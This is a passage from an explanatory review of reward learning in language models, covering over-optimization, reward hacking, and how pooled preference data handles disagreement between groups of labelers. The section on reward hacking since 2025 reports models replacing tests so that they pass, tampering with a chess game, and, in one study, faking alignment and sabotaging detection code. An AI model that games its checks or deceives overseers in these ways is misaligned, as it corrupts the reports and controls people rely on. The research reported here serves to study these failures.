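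In the simulations, the training maps had no lava and the test maps had 5%. Robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they received only raw measurements of the terrain and had no category for lava. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

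The drawback of this caution is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to addressing this. Their method also assumes that the designer's errors are random and that something close to the true reward is among the possibilities it considers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines these rewards as evidence of a single intention.

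The same applies to labelers' comparisons. A labeler who imagined a nurse as the user when comparing answers about potassium has given little evidence of which answer a patient would want.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

A reward model can also be wrong about familiar situations, and training favours whatever scores highly, including answers that do so by mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this by splitting the learned reward into two parts:

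r = c × q + (1 − c) × s

Here q is true quality, s is some other feature that raised scores in the preference data, and c, between 0 and 1, is the weight on true quality.

Suppose q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a cautious one, and c is 0.4. The reference model gives a correct, cautious answer 50% of the time (reward 0.4), a wrong, cautious answer 40% of the time (reward 0) and a wrong, confident answer 10% of the time (reward 0.6). This reward model would do well in a test, because given one correct and one wrong answer from the reference model, it would rank the correct one higher 80% of the time. The exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the following results.

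| Price of moving away from the reference model (β) | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model itself | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 8% |

A little optimization mostly removes the wrong, cautious answers. Further optimization shifts probability to the wrong, confident answer, and true quality falls far below where it started while the learned reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimization.

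*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

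They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In both curves, a determines the early gains and b the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

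Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, though its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty helped less than Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for it would suggest. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

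Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on performance that depends on both the amount of preference data and the KL divergence, and prove that a policy can reach it. They tested their scaling law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. In their experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, a model supplied the labels, so the curves describe the error of learning from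 a fixed judge, not the mistakes people make about what is good for them.

### Reward hacking in language models since 2025

Models can exploit automatic checks too. If a program rewards code for passing tests, a model can earn the reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a common definition of reward hacking covers only unwanted behaviour that scores highly on the reward used to train the model, so one can't identify reward hacking without knowing how training went. The definition includes sycophancy when a reward model favours it, but doesn't obviously cover cheating on a new task. For example, when told to beat a chess engine, reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing normally. That is reward hacking in this sense only if their training rewarded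 similar behaviour.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether learning to cheat in training affects behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on some of Anthropic's coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently.

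When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its harmful behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The reward function was the same with or without these instructions, so what a system learns from a reward also depends on the context in which it earns that reward. We can't tell from the study how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour, because the researchers chose environments that were easy to exploit and told the model how to exploit them.

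### Whether trained systems come to pursue reward

A system that finds unintended ways to score highly doesn't necessarily care about the score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally won't produce systems that care mainly about reward. By his test, a system cares mainly about reward if it would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

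Turner argues that when a robot puts trash in a can and a person presses a reward button, training strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward, training can't strengthen thoughts about reward. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but knowing this doesn't give it a motive to press the button. It may even have a motive to avoid pressing it, since the resulting reward could make it stop caring about trash.

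Turner argues that training favours systems that seek anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours those that seek reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, and so should favour those that seek it. If the rewarded object is the only red one, for example, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people care about food and friends. Turner concludes that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for reinforcing behaviour than as a statement of a goal, and that researchers should stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximize.

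Turner limits the argument about motives mainly to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, including the proximal policy optimization used in RLHF. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's reply that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

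Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn somewhat as brains do, considers the reward function much more important. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that it is a tiny part of the code with an enormous effect. If you reverse the sign of the reward in a program that learns board games, the program will become expert at losing. He also explains that a penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it can apply only when someone detects the lie.

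Byrnes agrees with Turner that a system's motives can differ from its reward. His example in *Reward Function Design* is a person who avoids an addictive drug because of learned values, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralization from the reward designer's point of view. He and Turner disagree mainly about what to do next. Byrnes wants to find reward functions that would make a powerful system care about people, while Turner wants to study directly how training shapes a system's thinking. These projects overlap, since someone must decide what to reinforce even in a reinforcement schedule.

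The CoinRun experiment refutes the claim that a system trained on a reward must, by definition, come to pursue that reward. The traffic experiment supports Byrnes's emphasis, since rewarding speed instead of commuting time was enough to make a capable system block the ramp. Neither experiment shows whether a language model that understands its own training would seek reward.

High scores in training can't show which goal a model has learned. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reward-seeking, a mixture of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training favours. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make several related motives just as plausible. The differences could matter a great deal after training. A coding model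 that wants its tests to pass and one that wants a high reward may both tamper with the tests, but only the second has a reason to alter the reward signal itself.

A better test would make the task and the reward conflict, just as moving the coin made getting the coin conflict with reaching the end of the level. Anthropic tried something close to this in 2024, when it trained models on increasingly serious forms of cheating and then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models rewrote it in well under 1% of trials. This is some evidence for Turner's view, though a model might leave the reward alone because it doesn't notice the opportunity or expects to get caught.

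### The gap with a single user

These failures can occur even when people agree. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes another that can arise with only one person. A reward often mixes what someone ultimately wants with their beliefs about how to get it. If the patient wrongly believes that giving up bananas is enough to lower potassium, they may prefer answers that recommend it. A reward model fitted to those choices would reward the advice itself, even when it does nothing for the patient's health.

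Developers can reduce errors of this kind through better measurement, such as by collecting more comparisons, varying the training situations, or asking the patient what the advice is for. But even with perfect measurement, the patient and the nurse would still want different answers.

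## What one reward learns from people who disagree

A reward model for the potassium question receives the question and the answers, but not whether a nurse or a patient judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model.

Hidden context includes who the labeler is and what instructions they followed. If some labelers judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the developers merge the data, the reward model has no information about which standard produced a given choice. The circumstances of a judgement, such as the day of the week, may also go unrecorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues even treat mistakes as hidden context, modeling them as a random amount added to the person's utility for each answer at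 that moment.

These causes call for different remedies. Developers can average out mistakes by collecting more judgements, and they can separate merged instructions if someone recorded them. Neither remedy helps when people want different things. But all of these causes look alike in anonymous comparisons. If u(a, z) is the utility of answer a in hidden context z, the data contain only p(a, b), the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

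### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other answers. Training on these preferences therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

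The utilities in the following version are invented for illustration.

| | Other content | Grant information |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to high-income students (80%) | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to low-income students (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 20% |

Grant information has the higher expected utility, but people prefer it in only 20% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly when σ(r(grant) − r(other)) = 0.2, so the difference in rewards is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

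Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often. The best policy's odds of giving the grant information are then 0.25 raised to the power 1/β. The policy gives it 20% of the time at β = 1, 6% of the time at β = 0.5, and about one time in a million at β = 0.1.

At β = 1, the policy gives the grant information to a random fifth of students, because its input doesn't show who is asking. A low-income student has a one in five chance of hearing about the grant, and four out of five of the students who hear about it don't want to. The result may still look fair, because the policy's answers match the students' split.

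Testing the reward model would not uncover the problem. It predicts perfectly how often a randomly chosen student prefers each answer.

### The pooled reward as a Borda count

With two answers, a pooled reward is higher for the one the majority prefers. With more than two, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. For a set of answers, the Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over all answers c, counting a as tied with itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to pooled comparisons give exactly this ranking.

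The proof relies on a property of the best fit. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in any one answer's reward leaves the loss unchanged, which means that for every answer a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the answers c. The left side is the total of a's predicted wins, and the right side is the total of its actual wins. Now suppose that a has a higher Borda count than b but no higher reward. The left side increases with an answer's own reward, so the predicted total for a can't exceed the one for b. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and a has more actual wins than b, which is a contradiction. The proof also works with a small penalty on large rewards, which developers need when one answer always wins and its reward would otherwise grow without limit.

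The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward function that can assign any value to each answer. In practice, labelers compare a few sampled answers and a neural network generalizes from them, so real rewards will follow the Borda count only approximately.

The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this case:

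| Answer | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

In this example, 60% of people prefer A to B, and A has more than twice B's expected utility. The learned reward still ranks B first, because B beats C in 90% of comparisons while A beats C in only 60%. The equations above give B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A.

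Without C, A would come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the labelers saw, and developers usually get those answers by sampling from a model.

### What comparisons leave out

Another way to calculate the Borda count is to replace each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, then average over people. In the college-aid example, each student's preferred answer is at the 75th percentile and the other is at the 25th, whether the difference in utility is 1 or 10. The average is 0.35 for the grant information and 0.65 for the other content.

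Pooling preserves the order of expected utilities if people's deviations from each answer's average utility are independent from answer to answer and follow the same distribution for every answer. An answer with a higher average is then more likely to win a direct comparison with one that has a lower average, and it does at least as well against every other answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a mild technical requirement that normal and uniform distributions meet.

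This condition suits careless mistakes, which are about as likely for one answer as for another, but not groups with different needs. In the college-aid example, the deviations for grant information are +8 for low-income students and −2 for high-income students, while those for other content are −0.8 and +0.2. The deviations differ in size between the two answers, and the group that is above average on one answer is below average on the other.

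In general, no fitting method can recover expected utility from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, people split evenly between A and B, so a method that uses only comparisons must rank A and B the same way in both and be wrong in at least one. Similarly, if grant information were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10, the other content would have the higher expected utility (0.8 versus 0.6), but no student's choice would change.

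Ordinary least-squares regression would recover people's average utility if they could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, but preferences have no common unit.

Defenders of the Borda count can reasonably argue that it treats everyone's ranking equally and doesn't require anyone to decide whose preference is stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A better objection is that the developers adopted the rule unintentionally, by choosing a model of noisy judgement that implies it, although the same data would also support some other voting rules. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find that systems across machine learning often combine people's preferences without anyone examining the rule they use.

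### An incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to vote tactically. The theorem implies that labelers have the same reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose the college chatbot's labelers also compare four poor answers, which every student ranks below both the grant information and the other content. If everyone is honest, the other content wins 96% of its comparisons and the grant information wins 84%. If the low-income students instead claim to prefer every poor answer to the other content, the other content's share drops to 80%. The grant information, still at 84%, then comes first, even though only a fifth of the students prefer it.

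The majority can do the same. If high-income students claim to prefer every poor answer to the grant information and low-income students answer honestly, the grant information's average share of comparisons won falls to 20%, while each poor answer wins 46%. The reward model then ranks four answers that nobody wants above the one that matters most to low-income students.

This shows that labelers can benefit from misreporting, but not that they actually misreport. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little to gain by doing so, while users who rate answers in a product they rely on have more. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

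### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single number. The spread represents how much the utility varies with hidden context, so it remains even with unlimited comparisons.

One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It predicts how often people prefer a to b from the chance that a random draw from a's distribution is higher than one from b's. When a labeler picks a, the loss is

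−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the mean of a is higher by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people prefer a 92% of the time. If b's standard deviation is 2, it predicts 69%. The model can therefore account for a divided vote with a wide spread as well as with a small difference in means. The other version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility values.

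To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers use r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible text explains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

They tested DPL on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original labelers, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

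The normal version of DPL had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² was lowest on the combined data, where the model's input didn't indicate which standard applied.

The researchers then took 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also tried risk-averse scoring, which uses the first percentile of a response's distribution instead of its mean. A response gets a low score if it would do very badly under some judgements, even if its average is high.

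| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

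Risk-averse scoring more than halved the categorical model's preference for harmful responses without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. But before risk-averse scoring, both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did, so their improvement over the standard model is smaller than the drop within each model. The researchers also created much of the hidden context themselves, and they tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

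Caution is useful when the disagreement is about harm, but it wouldn't help the low-income students. The true utilities of grant information have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4, while those of the other content have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If both are normally distributed, their first percentiles are −7.3 and −0.1, so a risk-averse chatbot would avoid mentioning the grant. Scoring by a low percentile favours answers that hardly anyone objects to, which works against an answer that is vital to a minority and useless to everyone else.

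DPL also can't escape the limits of comparison data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons don't determine the means and standard deviations in the normal version. Multiplying all of them by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves every prediction unchanged. (The value of r² stays the same too, so that measure survives.)

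Fang and colleagues solve this by collecting two extra labels for each response, one for whether it passes a low bar and one for whether it passes a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with divided preferences. But they derived the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the method's absolute scale came from those models and not from people's reports of how much an answer mattered to them.

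### How much labelers disagree

The theory matters only if real labelers disagree often. The contractors who judged responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but they were a small group working from shared instructions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a wider range of opinion by recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, wrote their own prompts, and rated up to four models' first responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects.

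The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants were included, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the comparisons it appeared in.

That 45% is well above the 25% expected if people chose among four responses at random, so participants shared some tastes. Besides differences between people, the figure reflects differences in what they asked about and possibly inconsistency in each person's choices. Comparing people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, is a closer test, and Kirk and colleagues found that their preferences still differed. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the researchers sought out contentious topics, so PRISM can't show how often people disagree about everyday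 requests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined more ordinary requests, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one labeler thought the first response was significantly better and at least one thought the second was. The researchers then looked for causes of disagreement in samples of the divided pairs, allowing for more than one cause per pair.

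| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The nurse and the patient would disagree about how long an answer should be and how much expertise it should assume. Errors, which would fit the idea that disagreement is noise, account for a minority of cases. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement.

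Developers often replace several labelers' votes with the majority's choice, which can hide this disagreement before training begins. In the college-aid example, if five random students judge each pair, the majority prefers the grant information only about 6% of the time instead of 20%, and the difference in rewards doubles to −2.8. Developers could keep the vote proportions instead, but Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can then represent a divided vote only as a smaller difference in rewards.

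Some developers remove the difficult cases. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. *Whose Gold?* (2026) adds that small leaderboards can hide large differences between groups of annotators on individual items.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. An AI judge behaved similarly on MultiPref, declaring a winner for 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

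DPL did only a little better on this natural disagreement. The researchers measured the probability that a reward model rated a random pair of responses that people disagreed about as more divisive than a random pair they agreed about, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The normal-distribution version of DPL, trained with its original loss, scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it was much worse than a Bradley–Terry model at predicting which response people preferred. A revised version that also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences scored 0.62 and 0.58 without losing accuracy. Everyday differences in taste are probably much harder to detect than two opposing sets of instructions.

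These figures may still understate how much people differ, because labelers can choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose between an ordinary model response and three the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, choices varied widely, although most people were near the middle on average.

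The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and together covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model included none that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured physical and economic security. Even PRISM's comparisons, which draw on 21 models, varied too little for standard training methods to learn these preferences.

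Instructing one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. They designed both the survey and the dataset to bring out differences, so neither measures how often people typically disagree.

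### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose 20% of judgements in the college-aid example favour the grant information. This could be because a fifth of the students always prefer it, or because every student has a 20% chance of picking it. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same rewards in both cases. But if the company asked every student twice, students with firm preferences would always repeat their choice, while students who each had a 20% chance would repeat theirs only 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

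*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. By coincidence, they chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally thought their choice much better and 58.6% when they had thought it slightly better.

If everyone had the same favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, two different people would also agree 68% of the time. So a disagreement rate of about 30% between labelers doesn't by itself show that they want different things. To show that, you would have to find that people agree with each other clearly less often than they agree with themselves on the same pairs. The experiment was small and tested an unusual task, how chatbots use what they remember about a user, so 68% is only a rough guide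 to other data.

Asking people how strongly they feel is of limited help. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of whether strong preferences from some annotators predict another annotator's held-out choice. Even if they do, the result could reflect either a large difference in reward or a small difference that people judge with little noise.

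A repeated choice does not always reveal a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some judgements express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on how the task presents the options, and some express no preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that people may also read an ambiguous request differently. Labelers who disagree for that reason might agree if they knew what the user meant.

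Another approach is to group like-minded labelers, but the early evidence for it is weak. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 people who had compared text summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The models predicted choices correctly 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a model trained on both groups. All three results are too close to chance to show that the groups had different tastes.

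How a model represents noise also matters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, a common way to allow for differences between annotators is to give each one a rationality parameter. This number multiplies the difference in rewards, so a higher value means more predictable choices. This works if annotators share goals and differ only in how careful they are.

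Fitting a separate rationality parameter for each student would make matters worse in the college-aid example. The shared reward favours the other content, so if the parameter can't be negative, the best fit for a low-income student who always picks the grant information is zero. The model would then treat that student's choices as random and ignore them when fitting the reward, which would favour the other content even more strongly.

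## How well one compromise can serve everyone

A chatbot that can't tell which student is asking has to give every student the same answer, or the same mix of answers. In the college-aid example, a pooled reward with a weak KL penalty leads the chatbot to give everyone the other content. The company could do better on average in two ways.

| What the chatbot does | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility |
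|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the answer with the higher pooled reward (other content) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gives everyone the answer with the higher average utility (grant information) | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Gives each group the answer it prefers | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

A different rule for combining the students' preferences would take the chatbot from 0.8 to 2.0, a gain of 1.2. Gaining another 0.8, to reach 2.8, would require giving different students different answers. A developer who confuses these two gaps may keep looking for a better voting rule when only information about the user would help.

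### An impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that RLHF with a single reward can't serve a diverse population. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The population consists of groups. Each group u has its own probabilities of preferring one response to another, and supplies a share η(u) of the feedback.
2. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each reward is a weighted sum of features of the response.
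3. With unlimited data, the pooled reward predicts the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares.
4. Group u is unusual. Its preferences differ from those of some group j by more than any other group's do, and the margin is ε.

The pooled reward is therefore wrong for group u. Its feature weights differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η(u))/(4D), where D is an upper bound on the size of the features. A policy trained on the pooled reward then serves the group less well than one trained on the group's own reward. Chakraborty and colleagues call this shortfall the alignment gap. Their lower bound on it grows with both ε and 1 − η(u), so it is highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

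The premise about average probabilities is only approximately true. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several. The bound also depends on constants that describe the features and the training, so the theorem implies a gap, but not necessarily a large one.

The theorem mainly concerns the loss from a shared answer, because it compares the pooled policy with the best policy for one group alone. In the college-aid example, the gap is 10 for each low-income student and 0 for each high-income student. The average gap of 2.0 is the sum of the loss from a shared answer and the aggregation loss. If the company switched to grant information, the aggregation loss would disappear, but each high-income student would have a gap of 1. When the groups' best policies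 differ, any single policy leaves some group with a gap. The theorem therefore can't show that RLHF combines preferences badly, or that another rule for choosing one policy would avoid the problem.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a rule called max-min. They sort the labelers into groups, fit a reward to each group, and look for the policy that maximizes the lowest expected reward of any group, minus the usual KL penalty. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and takes a training step to raise that reward.

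They first tested max-min with GPT-2 on film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could satisfy both groups with almost no loss to either.

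Chakraborty and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. For one pair, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was only 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers also measured how often each trained policy beat the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the win rate for the first group and then for the second, in percent.

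| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one training, without lowering the larger group's. But a single reward trained on equally sized groups achieved between about half and four-fifths of that gain, so much of the benefit may come from balancing the data. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

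Max-min does poorly in the college-aid example, where the two groups' interests conflict. Let q be the probability that the chatbot gives the grant information. A low-income student expects 10q and a high-income student expects 1 − q. Max-min maximizes the lower of the two, which is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/11. Each group then gets 10/11, so the average is about 0.91. That is barely above the pooled reward's 0.8 and less than half of what giving everyone the grant information would achieve.

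Under max-min, low-income students would hear about the grant only 9% of the time, compared with 20% under the pooled reward with β = 1. A rule meant to protect the worst-off group therefore gives these students less than the majority's vote does. This happens because max-min equalizes the two groups' expected benefits, and it treats a small chance of a benefit worth 10 as equal to a near-certain benefit worth 1.

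### Comparing utilities between people

That result depends on the numbers we chose for the low-income students. Since the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, we can shift or rescale these numbers without changing any choice the students would make.

| Low-income utility of other content | Low-income utility of grant information | Max-min probability of grant information | Single answer with the higher average |
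|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1/11 | Grant information |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Other content |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | Grant information |

The policy that max-min selects depends on both the unit and the zero point of each group's utility scale, while the policy with the highest average depends only on the units, because adding a constant to one group's utilities changes every policy's average by the same amount.

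This difference matters for learned rewards because the Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of a group's reward by how consistently its members choose, but leaves the zero point free. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards always give the same ranking whichever of the equivalent reward functions one starts from. This rules out max-min. They prefer an average that counts every user equally, but they describe the choice as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

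Even an equally weighted average of users' rewards involves a judgement, because the scale of each person's rewards depends on how consistently they choose. Someone who wavers between two answers will have a small difference in reward between them, and so little influence on the average, even if the decision matters enormously to them.

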